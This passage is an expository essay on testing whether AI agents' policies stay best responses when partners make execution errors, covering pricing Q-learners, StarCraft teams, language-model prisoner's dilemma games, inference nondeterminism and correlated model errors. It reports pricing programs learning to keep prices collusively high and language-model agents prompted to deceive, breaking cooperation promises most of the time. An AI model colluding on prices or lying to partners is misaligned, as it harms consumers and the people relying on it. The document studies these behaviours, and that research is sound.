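Forcing the partner to err in every test game avoids this problem. In the proceed/abort game, aborting earns 1 less than proceeding when the partner acts as intended and 99 more when it errs. The tester can use these two measurements to calculate the average gain from aborting, 100ε − 1, at any error rate ε. In longer tasks, the tester can start games just after an error, but must then weight each starting point by its probability.

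### What a gain can and cannot show

If a challenger earns more than the tested policy against the same noisy opponents, the tested policy is not a best response to them. This is true however the tester found the challenger, which could be a hand-written rule, an older version of the program, or a policy trained at a higher error rate, where the relevant mistakes come up more often.

Failing to find a gain shows much less, because the training may have missed a better policy. The measured gain is therefore only a lower bound on the true one. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites evidence that about two thirds of deep reinforcement learning runs fail to produce a sensible policy in continuous control tasks. If each run failed independently at that rate, five runs would all fail 13% of the time. Testing five agents with six error rates and three error models,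 at five runs per combination, would take 450 training runs and would still not prove that the policies pass.

A gain under one error model also does not prove that the policy fails Selten's test. In the earlier game with actions T and B, a tester who makes the slip to R more likely than the slip to M will find that B beats T, but T passes under the opposite assumption. To show a failure, the tester must rule out every pattern of rare errors. In a two-player game where each player chooses once, the tester can do this by finding a challenger that weakly dominates the tested policy.

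Many experiments measure only how far an agent's score falls when errors occur, not whether its policy is still a best response. Proceeding earns 4 without errors and 3.5 when the partner errs 0.5% of the time, but it is still the best response. A bad policy's score can rise. In Guess-the-Ace, a Player 2 who always says "ace" earns nothing if Player 1 never errs. If Player 1 makes the offer by mistake 1% of the time, that policy earns about 19 cents per game, while the other reply would earn $9.81.

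### Pricing programs forced to cut their prices

Economists have used forced mistakes to find out why pricing programs keep prices high. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated two competing firms that set prices by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every situation. Each program chose from 15 prices and based its choice only on the two firms' prices in the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations. The programs explored with an ε-greedy rule, choosing prices at random with a probability that fell towards zero. Their final average profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

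The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other program responded by lowering its own price, and prices typically returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that made the cut lost more in the price war than it had gained.

So one-period price cuts were unprofitable. But Selten's test also requires that starting the price war be a best response once the cut has happened. In the earlier entry game, the incumbent's threat to fight also kept the newcomer out, even though carrying it out would have hurt the incumbent.

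Calvano and colleagues could check this exactly because there were only 225 situations. They froze one program's policy, calculated the best response to it in every situation, and compared that with what the other program had learned. In about half of the sessions at their main settings, both programs were playing best responses at the prices they normally charged. Across all 225 situations, the programs lost just under 2% on average compared with the best response. They very rarely played a best response in every situation, which subgame perfection would require. These calculations cover situations that arise only after a mistake, but they assume no further mistakes follow, so they do not measure best responses under noise.

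The price war looks like a punishment, but other policies can produce the same pattern. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, demonstrate this with a version that has only two prices. The profits per period, with Firm 1's first, are:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 0.3375, 0.3375 | 0.1180, 0.3679 |
| **Low** | 0.3679, 0.1180 | 0.2229, 0.2229 |

Suppose both firms charge the high price except after a period when only Firm 1 charged the low price. If a tester forces Firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Firm 1 gains 0.0304 from the cut and loses 0.1146 in the next period, just as if Firm 2 had punished it.

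These policies are not an equilibrium, however, because Firm 1 does not react if Firm 2 cuts its price. Firm 2 could charge the low price in every period and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, about 9% more. Forcing a single price cut on Firm 1 does not reveal this, but training a best response for Firm 2 would.

Epivent and Lambin (2024) raise a related doubt in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. They found that pricing programs also start price wars after a rival raises its price, which is hard to explain as punishment for cheating. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to a different critique, about how the programs explore. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive policies.

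### Best responses to a rival that errs

Den Boer and colleagues also calculated best responses under noise. In their two-price game, a policy picks a price for each of four situations, so there are only 16 policies and 256 pairs of policies. They assumed the rival follows its policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the two prices at random. A random pick matches the intended price half the time, so the rival charges the wrong price with probability ε/2. Each firm allows for its rival's errors but not its own, as in quasi-perfect equilibrium.

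They found three equilibria, with both firms using the same policy in each. When firms value a profit in the next period at 95% of the same profit now, the equilibria are:

- *Always low.* Both firms always charge the low price. This is an equilibrium at every error rate.
- *Grim trigger.* Each firm charges the high price only if both did so in the previous period. This is an equilibrium for ε below about 0.515.
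- *Win-stay, lose-shift.* Each firm charges the high price if both charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. This is an equilibrium for ε below about 0.292.

All three remain equilibria as ε goes to zero, so none of them fails the test under this error model. But their results differ widely when errors actually happen. Suppose each firm charges the wrong price 1% of the time. Under grim trigger, one mistaken price cut leads both firms to charge the low price until they both charge the high price by mistake in the same period, which happens on average once in 10,000 periods. In the long run, both charge the high price in only 0.5% of periods.

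Under win-stay, lose-shift, a mistaken price cut leads to one period of low prices, after which both firms return to the high price. Both charge the high price in about 96% of periods and earn an average of 0.333 each, compared with 0.224 under grim trigger. Yet grim trigger remains an equilibrium at higher error rates than win-stay, lose-shift does. The highest error rate at which a policy is still a best response is therefore a poor guide to how well the agents recover from errors.

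The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations of Q-learning in the two-price game. As the calculation predicted, grim trigger began to spread only after the exploration rate fell below 0.515, at period 6,633, and win-stay, lose-shift began to spread only after it fell below 0.292, at period 12,308. In the end, 41% of pairs used win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% used grim trigger and 3.6% always charged the low price. The other 53% were not in equilibrium, although many of them charged high prices.

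The results also depended on how quickly exploration declined. About 55% of pairs learned one of the two high-price equilibria under the slowest schedule, but only about 1% did under the fastest.

Later work is broadly consistent with these results. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in its simulated market learned win-stay, lose-shift. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes experiments in which Q-learning programs did not collude when their ε-greedy exploration was frequent enough. It also reports that collusion broke down when researchers moved trained policies from the training environment to a market. A best response to the training partner may be a poor response to a new one, even without execution errors.

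Frick repeated the forced-deviation test with soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that can choose any price in a range. The programs could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of cases, the rival's reaction made a one-period deviation unprofitable. Profitable deviations typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. Like the 2020 price-cut test, this experiment did not measure performance or best responses under continuing noise, and a rival that occasionally charged the wrong price could change which deviations are profitable.

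### Random slips in StarCraft

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, tested teams of agents that fight battles in the video game StarCraft. On a difficult map called "corridor", the software had a fixed probability, called the slip probability, of replacing each agent's chosen action with a random valid one. The random action could match the chosen one, so the true error rate was slightly lower than the slip probability.

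The researchers compared three training methods. MAPPO rewards agents only for the team's results. SCIC adds a reward for actions that immediately influence teammates. Their own method, MAGIC, looks for effects on teammates over several steps and rewards them mainly when they seem to help the team. The average win rates over five training runs were:

| Slip probability | MAPPO | SCIC | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
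| 0 | 54.8% | 72.6% | 83.4% |
| 5% | 48.3% | 64.1% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 51.5% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

MAGIC had the highest average win rate at every slip probability, but its win rate also fell the most. At a 20% slip probability, it won 41% as often as it did without slips, while MAPPO won 56% as often. The differences between the methods at 20% are too small to mean much, because the standard deviation between runs was seven to eight percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute MAGIC's shrinking lead to the random slips, which make it harder to predict how one agent's action will affect its teammates.

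This experiment measured performance under noise and did not test whether the agents' policies were best responses. The slips were present during both training and evaluation, so the agents had a chance to adapt to them. Even a perfectly adapted team would probably win less often when a fifth of its commands are random, so the fall from 83.4% to 34.2% does not show how much of the loss was avoidable.

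To find out, the researchers could freeze a team trained with 10% slips, retrain one agent among its noisy teammates, and see whether the team's win rate rises above 62.3%. Retraining the whole team would be a different test, because Selten's covers only changes by one agent at a time. In the proceed/abort game with an error rate of 0.5%, for example, two agents that both abort could earn more if both switched to proceeding, but neither gains by switching alone.

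### Action noise in other cooperative teams

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covered many more tasks and conditions. Its 82,620 experiments cover every combination of 18 tasks, 34 training configurations, five random seeds and 27 test conditions. The tasks include manipulating objects with robot hands, flying groups of drones, controlling traffic lights and regulating power grid voltage.

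The researchers trained the teams without disturbances, froze their policies, and then mixed in actions from another policy. These made up 10% of actions when every agent was affected and 20% when only one was. They were either random or came from one of two kinds of policy designed to do as much damage as possible.

The study defines *robustness* as the score while the disturbance continues, and *resilience* as the score after it stops, starting from the disturbed state. The resilience test is like starting a game just after an error. Both tests measure only performance, because the researchers did not train a replacement for an unaffected agent to see whether it could do better.

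The teams coped best with action noise when trained with MADDPG, a method that adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, explore less as training goes on, and their policies become more predictable. Teams trained with these two methods were less robust to action noise but handled noisy observations better. The researchers suggest that MADDPG's continued noise explains its advantage. If so, forcing mistakes during training can make policies more robust to action noise even when nobody computes an equilibrium.

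Robustness to action noise had little connection with robustness to noisy observations or to changes in the environment. Robustness to errors by one agent also had little connection with robustness to errors by all of them. A tester who injects only one kind of error should not expect the result to apply to other kinds. Under mild disturbances, the teams that scored best without noise also tended to be the most robust, but this relationship weakened as disturbances grew more severe.

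The damaging policies show that much of the machinery for a best-response test already exists. To build the strongest of them, researchers train a policy for one or more agents while the rest of the team stays frozen. A best-response test would train a policy in the same way, but to raise an unaffected agent's reward while its teammates make errors. (The next section discusses training against worst-case faults.)

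### Language models that defect by accident

Accidental defections are a natural test for language-model agents, because a partner cannot tell from one defection whether it was deliberate. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied this with Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model. Two copies played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points, and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received 0.

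The software reversed each agent's choice with 10% probability, and the prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action. The researchers instructed agents to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and ran 30 games for each pairing. In 15 of those games, each agent could also send the other a one-sentence message every round.

After both agents had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If these probabilities stayed constant, returning would take on average about 11 rounds without messages and between four and five with them. Without messages, the neutral agents' choices resembled unforgiving rules, such as answering each defection with two, while with messages they resembled more forgiving ones.

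These figures do not isolate recovery from accidents. If both agents intend to cooperate, both will defect by accident in only 1% of rounds, so most mutual defections involve at least one deliberate choice. In one game that the researchers describe in detail, cooperation began to break down when an agent defected on purpose to test its opponent, and both eventually defected until the last round. A cleaner experiment would reverse one action in an otherwise cooperative game and count the rounds until both agents cooperate again.

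Messages also give dishonest agents an excuse. After promising to cooperate, deceptive agents chose to defect 83% of the time, while neutral agents did so 1% of the time and benevolent agents never did. The researchers could still tell accidents from lies by examining the model's internal activity. In 25 of the 1261 rounds where a deceptive agent had promised cooperation, it chose to cooperate but the software reversed the action. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity separated these 25 rounds from the broken promises perfectly, while a classifier given only the messages did little better than chance. A partner in an ordinary game would have only the messages and past actions.

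Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured performance and behaviour under noise, not best responses. Returning to cooperation is not always a best response. Suppose the partner uses tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's previous action, and the software reverses 10% of the partner's choices. When the partner intends to cooperate, an agent earns an average of 2.7 points by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting, so it earns 1.9 fewer points in that round if it cooperates. But cooperating also makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, which adds an average of 2.4 points if the agent cooperates again.

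In a long game, the 2.4 points outweigh the 1.9. But the prompt gave the game only a 70% chance of continuing after each round, which reduces the expected benefit to 1.68, so an agent that believed the prompt would do better by sometimes defecting. An agent that knew the game would last 30 rounds should cooperate until near the end. A tester has to fix the length of the game before deciding whether an agent's reaction to an error was a mistake.

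Accidental defections also occur without anyone injecting them. In the simulations described in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the software prompts a model again if it cannot interpret the reply as a valid action, and records a defection if the second reply is also unusable. These errors can turn cooperation into defection but not the reverse. If 1% of decisions are recorded as defections this way, about 18% of ten-round games between two models will contain at least one.

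The direction of the errors can matter more than their frequency. If random errors reverse two tit-for-tat players' choices in both directions, the players both cooperate in a quarter of rounds in the long run, however rare the errors are. If errors can only turn cooperation into defection, the players eventually reach mutual defection and never leave it. A test that reverses actions symmetrically would not reveal this permanent defection.

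Choosing a realistic error rate is difficult too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates one by comparing each model's play with the simple rule it most resembles, such as tit-for-tat. The models departed from their nearest rule in 7.3% to 21.2% of rounds. According to the study, 20% is a fairer noise level than the usual 5% for two of the five main models. However, a model that departs from tit-for-tat may be following a more complicated policy. These departures are not execution errors, because the software carries out the action the model chose, but a partner may have to prepare for them in the same way.

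Some agents try to infer whether a defection was deliberate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) models the other agent's intention as a hidden state and each observed action as noisy evidence about it. Suppose a partner deliberately defects in 5% of rounds. If the software reverses 1% of the partner's actions, an observed defection has a 16% chance of being accidental. If it reverses 10%, the chance is 68%. Forgiving an isolated defection makes more sense in the second case, but deliberate defectors are also harder to identify. In the study, two agents that both try to infer each other's intentions tend to fail together instead of cooperating once noise exceeds a certain level.

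A tester could show that a language model is not playing a best response under noise without training anything. Tirapongprasert and colleagues classified the models' play by comparing it with rules from a public library of prisoner's dilemma strategies. The tester could replace one model with each of these rules in turn and have the rule play the other model at a 10% error rate. If any rule earned more than the model it replaced, that model was not playing a best response.

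## Whether real execution errors resemble trembles

Selten's test for games with several decisions assumes that a player has some chance of taking any available action at each decision, and that each mistake is independent of all others, including the same player's other mistakes. Measurements made on language models in 2025 and 2026 contradict both assumptions for some common kinds of error.

### Which actions have any chance of happening

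A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a language model run at temperature zero often doesn't give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B, a large model, gave 80 different answers when asked 1000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman.

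The variation starts with rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one request depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator does not remove this variation because the seed controls only the sampling.

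These errors do not look like trembles. The 1000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which is 102,000 choices without a deviation. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the underlying probabilities in four smaller models while varying the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, but those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Rounding can therefore reverse the ranking of two nearly tied options, but it does not give a very unlikely option a realistic chance.

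This matters for the common-payoff game, where Selten's test rejects (a, c) because Player 2 might slip to d. Suppose Player 2 is a language model at temperature zero. If it gives c a probability of 0.999, rounding will almost certainly never make it choose d, so Player 1 loses nothing by choosing a. But if it gives c 0.501 and d 0.499, it could realistically slip to d, and Player 1 should choose b.

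Designers can also remove this source of error by using routines that always add numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1000 answers were identical. These routines are slower, however. In a separate test, 1000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a slowdown of about 34%.

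### The policy trained and the policy served

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use one program to generate answers and another to update the model. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, so they give the same token different probabilities. If "the policy" means the version in the training program, the version that generates answers sometimes takes a different action from the one the policy selects.

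*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a maths problem. After the words "The problem states", the serving program continued with "that", while the training program assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. The two programs' probabilities differed little on average, but for a few tokens one was nearly three times the other.

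To test whether this matters, the researchers built a serving program that matches the training program exactly, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with it and once with a standard serving program. The reward on new problems reached 0.534 with the matching program, but with the standard one it fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. In a smaller model's first ten training steps, 17.3% of the changes to token probabilities went in the wrong direction when measured in the serving program.

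The researchers found a systematic skew in the training signal, which differed between tokens that training was meant to encourage and tokens it was meant to discourage, whereas small independent errors would tend to average out over so many tokens. A partner that plays against the served model repeatedly may also meet the same deviation each time the same situation comes up.

The usual correction reweights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the preceding text. A different word early in an answer can lead to contexts that the training program's version would rarely reach, where later choices also differ.

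### Errors that make further errors likelier

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Language models received a list of words with a number for each. In every turn they were given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, only 14% of runs would contain a mistake by then.

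To separate the effect of earlier errors from any effect of conversation length, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

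Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation helped the other models.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that seeing a wrong solution can make reasoning models less accurate. They showed 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, mostly written by other models, and asked them to check these before writing their own. Performance typically fell by 10–20%. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 17.5% with one wrong solution, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 88.75% to 88.13%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

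The new errors also resembled the old ones. In a puzzle where the solution is an arithmetic expression, attempts the models made after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it in structure than attempts made without seeing it. The two studies' results may differ because Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models did not look back at their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told theirs to examine the wrong solution.

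If "the policy" means the whole model, these are bad choices by the policy, not execution errors. But faults outside the model can also persist from one request to the next. In August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Claude models went to the wrong type of server. Anthropic reports that this peaked at 0.18% of requests to one model on one cloud platform, and that the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. If the errors had been independent, two requests in a row would both have gone wrong about three times in a million. With sticky routing, the rate would have been much closer to the 0.18% for a single request.

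### A surprising move as evidence

If errors tend to repeat, a player who sees one mistake should expect more. In the late 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore, much like Reny, objected that the other players should treat an irrational move as evidence. He argued that a rational player sticks to the equilibrium because of what would happen after a departure from it, so an analyst needs a model of how irrational players behave.

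In the Out/In/stop/go game, Player 2's best move after a surprising In depends on r, the chance that Player 1 errs again by picking D. Player 2 should go only if r is below two thirds.

With independent trembles, r is just the ordinary error rate ε, and going is clearly right. Now suppose that a share ω of programs is defective and always plays In followed by D, while the rest err with probability ε at each decision. After seeing In, Player 2 should calculate

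r = (ω + (1 − ω)ε²) / (ω + (1 − ω)ε).

This exceeds two thirds when ω is more than about 2ε. For example, if 0.3% of programs are defective and healthy ones err 0.1% of the time, r is about 75% and Player 2 should stop. As healthy programs become more reliable, a surprising move becomes stronger evidence of a defect. If ε goes to zero while ω stays fixed, r goes to 1, which is the opposite of what happens in Selten's limit.

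The type of defect also matters. If defective programs choose at random between the two actions at each decision, r is never above one half, and Player 2 should go no matter how common such programs are. Cheng and colleagues' results show how an earlier error could change what Player 2 should do. If picking C required solving one of their competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B would fail 48% of the time without a wrong solution in its context, and Player 2 should go. With a wrong solution in its context, it would fail 82.5% of the time, and Player 2 should stop.

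Selten's trembles are one reply to Binmore because they treat mistakes as independent accidents, which are no evidence about a player's later moves. Whether a given machine's errors are independent in this way is an empirical question.

The objection also does not apply when the player who made the surprising move will not move again. In the price-war game, the incumbent earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, whatever faulty reasoning led the newcomer to enter.

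*Grappling With the Centipede* takes the objection seriously and defends backward induction only for "BI-terminating" games, in which each player's backward-induction move is to end the game at once. The game above is not BI-terminating, because Player 2's backward-induction move is to go.

*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* proposes that players expect equilibrium play until someone departs from it, and from then on choose the action with the best worst case. If Player 1 unexpectedly chooses In, Player 2 would stop, because stopping guarantees 1 point while going could yield 0. Player 1 chooses Out in any case, so the result is (Out, stop), which fails Selten's test when errors at separate decisions are independent. The worst-case rule is a cautious one for a program that has no information about how its partner fails. But if the partner errs independently 1% of the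 time, stopping loses an average of 1.97 points compared with going each time the situation arises.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Selten's test also assumes that one player's mistakes are independent of another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes, even when they were from different companies.

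*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure of 87% for legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident wrong answers to science questions, but it used only 46 questions and the result was not statistically significant.

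Agreement between two wrong answers does not tell us how often two models are wrong at the same time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this directly for models judging whether statements are true. If two models accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

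p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the result for independent errors. Using readings of the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With one type of reading, choosing a checker from another family reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type, it slightly increased them. At these models' error rates, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors.

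When errors are rare, correlation matters much more. If two models each err 1% of the time and the correlation is 0.26, they err together 0.27% of the time, 27 times as often as independent models would. In Selten's limit, double errors become negligible compared with single ones. But if the correlation stays at 0.26 as the error rates fall, a double error remains about a quarter as likely as an error by a given model.

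Most of these shared errors are wrong judgements rather than execution errors, but agents that run on the same equipment can share execution errors too. According to InfoQ (2025), the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and a separate misconfiguration affected requests to two other Claude models over the same four days. A team of agents using one of those models would have been exposed to the same fault simultaneously.

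### When shared slips help

Shared errors are bad for a pair in which one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, but they can be good for a pair that has to act alike. In the proceed/abort game, the danger is proceeding alone. Suppose commands to proceed sometimes fail, with probability ε, and the agent then aborts. If the two agents are copies that always slip together, neither ever proceeds alone. Each earns

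4(1 − ε) + 3ε = 4 − ε,

which is more than the 3 from aborting for any ε below 1. At an error rate of 2%, they earn 3.98 each. With independent slips they would earn only 2.02, and proceeding stops being an equilibrium once the error rate passes 1%.

For correlations between these extremes, intending to proceed is a best response as long as

ε < 1 / (100(1 − ρ)).

A correlation of 0.26 raises the threshold only from 1% to 1.35%, but a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 10%. Two robots that share one radio link might therefore work together more safely than two with separate links of the same quality, provided that a link failure stops both.

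Correlation can even reverse the test's verdict in the common-payoff game, where the only bad outcome is (a, d). Selten's test accepts only (b, c). Suppose each player's action switches to the other one with probability 1%. The number of bad outcomes per 10,000 games depends on the correlation between the two players' slips:

| Correlation | Players intend (b, c) | Players intend (a, c) |
|---|---|---|
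| **0** | 1 | 99 |
| **0.26** | 27 | 73 |
| **0.5** | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| **1** | 100 | 0 |

If the slips always happen together, (a, c) turns into (b, d), which is harmless, while (b, c) turns into (a, d). Once the correlation between slips exceeds about 0.5, Player 1 does better by intending a when Player 2 intends c, so the profile that passes the test is no longer an equilibrium given how the machines actually fail.

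Game theory has mostly studied players who choose independently. Hillas and Kohlberg's survey, *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, discusses correlated equilibrium but deals mainly with the independent case.

### Planning for the worst replacement action

Designers who do not know what their machines' errors look like can plan for the worst ones. In an *action-robust decision process*, a single agent follows its policy π with probability 1 − ε at each step, and an imaginary adversary chooses the action otherwise. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses this model. The agent looks for the policy that solves

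max over π, min over π′ of V((1 − ε)π + επ′),

where V is the expected total reward and π′ is the adversary's policy. The mixture has the same form as the tremble in Selten's model, but the adversary picks the replacement actions and ε does not go to zero. In each situation, the value is 1 − ε times the value of the best action plus ε times the value of the worst. If slips were uniformly random, the average over all actions would take the place of the worst.

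The solution guarantees a minimum expected reward whatever the replacement actions are. If slips are random, the agent gives up reward for protection it does not need. Suppose a robot can take a short route past a drop, worth 10, or a long route worth 9. With probability 1%, a slip on the short route replaces the robot's command with one of ten others, one of which sends it over the edge for a reward of −100. The adversary would pick that one, so the short route is worth only 8.9 in the worst case and the robot takes the long route. With random slips the short route is worth 9.89, so the robot gives up an average of 0.89 per trip.

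The model also does not cover errors that come in bursts, like those caused by sticky routing, so it is less conservative than it looks. The adversary chooses which error happens, but the chance of an error is still ε at every step, whatever happened before.

Planning for the worst case can also leave ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that several policies may do equally well in the worst case but differ when conditions are milder. Guess-the-Ace has the same problem, because both of Player 2's replies earn zero in the worst case, when Player 1 quits. The paper proposes choosing, among the policies that are best in the worst case, one that also does as well as possible in other conditions. It proves that such a policy always exists and can be found with little extra computation.

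### Teammates that may have failed for good

*Byzantine-robust* learning drops the assumption that errors are independent over time. In computer science, a Byzantine failure is one in which a component may behave in any way, including maliciously. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models a team in which one member may fail at the start of a run. If it does, an adversary chooses all of that agent's actions until the run ends, and the other agents do not know which one has failed.

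Let θ stand for which agent, if any, has failed, and H for what an agent has observed so far. The team looks for policies that solve

max over π of E[min over π̂ of V_θ(π, π̂)],

where π̂ is the adversary's policy and the average E uses each agent's current belief about θ, given H. Agents update this belief by Bayes' rule, so a strange action makes them more suspicious of whoever took it, as Binmore's objection requires. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, though it may require agents to randomise. In the long run and against the worst adversary, it does at least as well as policies that never update their beliefs.

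In tests on a small matrix game, a foraging game and StarCraft battles, the method performed about as well against the worst adversary as an idealised version that knew which agent had failed. Across several kinds of disturbance, its average reward was about 6% higher than the baselines' in the first two games and 25% higher in StarCraft. When no agent failed, it did about as well as ordinary training.

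One of the disturbances was a teammate that acted randomly for the whole run, which differs from a healthy teammate that slips occasionally. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% belief that a teammate has failed, and assumes that failed teammates take a wrong action half the time and healthy ones 1% of the time. One wrong action raises that belief to 34%, and two in a row raise it to 96%. If the errors were in fact independent slips, the agent would stop trusting a healthy teammate.

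### Faults at the worst moment

In a *fault-switching game*, agents recover after each fault, but an opponent chooses when the faults happen. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, add two extra learners to the training of a cooperative team. A "Switcher" decides at each step whether to make an agent malfunction, and which one. An "Adversary" then chooses the faulty action, either at random or to do as much damage as possible. The team maximises its expected reward, while the Switcher maximises

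−E Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ + c × Fₜ),

where Rₜ is the team's reward at step t, Fₜ is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault and 0 otherwise, c is the cost of a fault to the Switcher, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Because of the cost, the Switcher causes a fault only where it does enough damage. Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a unique value and that a form of Q-learning converges to it, although the proof does not cover the deep neural networks in their experiments.

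The cost c is hard to choose because it stands in for the probability of a fault. Suppose the only possible fault in the proceed/abort game is a failed command to proceed, which lowers the pair's total payoff from 8 to −93. If c is below 101, the Switcher causes the fault whenever both agents proceed, so they learn to abort and earn 3 each. But if real faults are independent and have a probability of only 0.1%, proceeding would earn them 3.9 each. If c is above 101, the Switcher never causes the fault, so the agents do not prepare for it. Mguni and colleagues also warn that teams become overcautious as c approaches zero. Another version of their method limits the number of faults instead of attaching a cost to each one.

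Training with a Switcher, which chooses when an agent malfunctions, can still prepare agents well for random faults. During testing, an agent malfunctioned with a fixed probability at each step. Agents trained with the Switcher had average returns 11% higher in a traffic game, 21% higher in a chase and 45% higher in foraging than agents trained with the same algorithm but no Switcher. In StarCraft, the gain was 115% in a battle with three units but only 9% with eight, where losing one unit matters less. These averages come from only three training runs.

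In the chase, training with a Switcher also worked better than training with randomly timed faults, probably because random faults seldom occur when they do the most harm, so the team gets little practice at handling the most harmful ones.

Mguni and colleagues also compared their fault-switching method with Li and colleagues' method in four games. The two methods did about equally well when the same agent was faulty throughout. When any agent could malfunction at any step, which is closer to independent trembles, the fault-switching method did better in all four games. Li and colleagues' agents had learned to look for one permanently faulty teammate, which this test didn't include.
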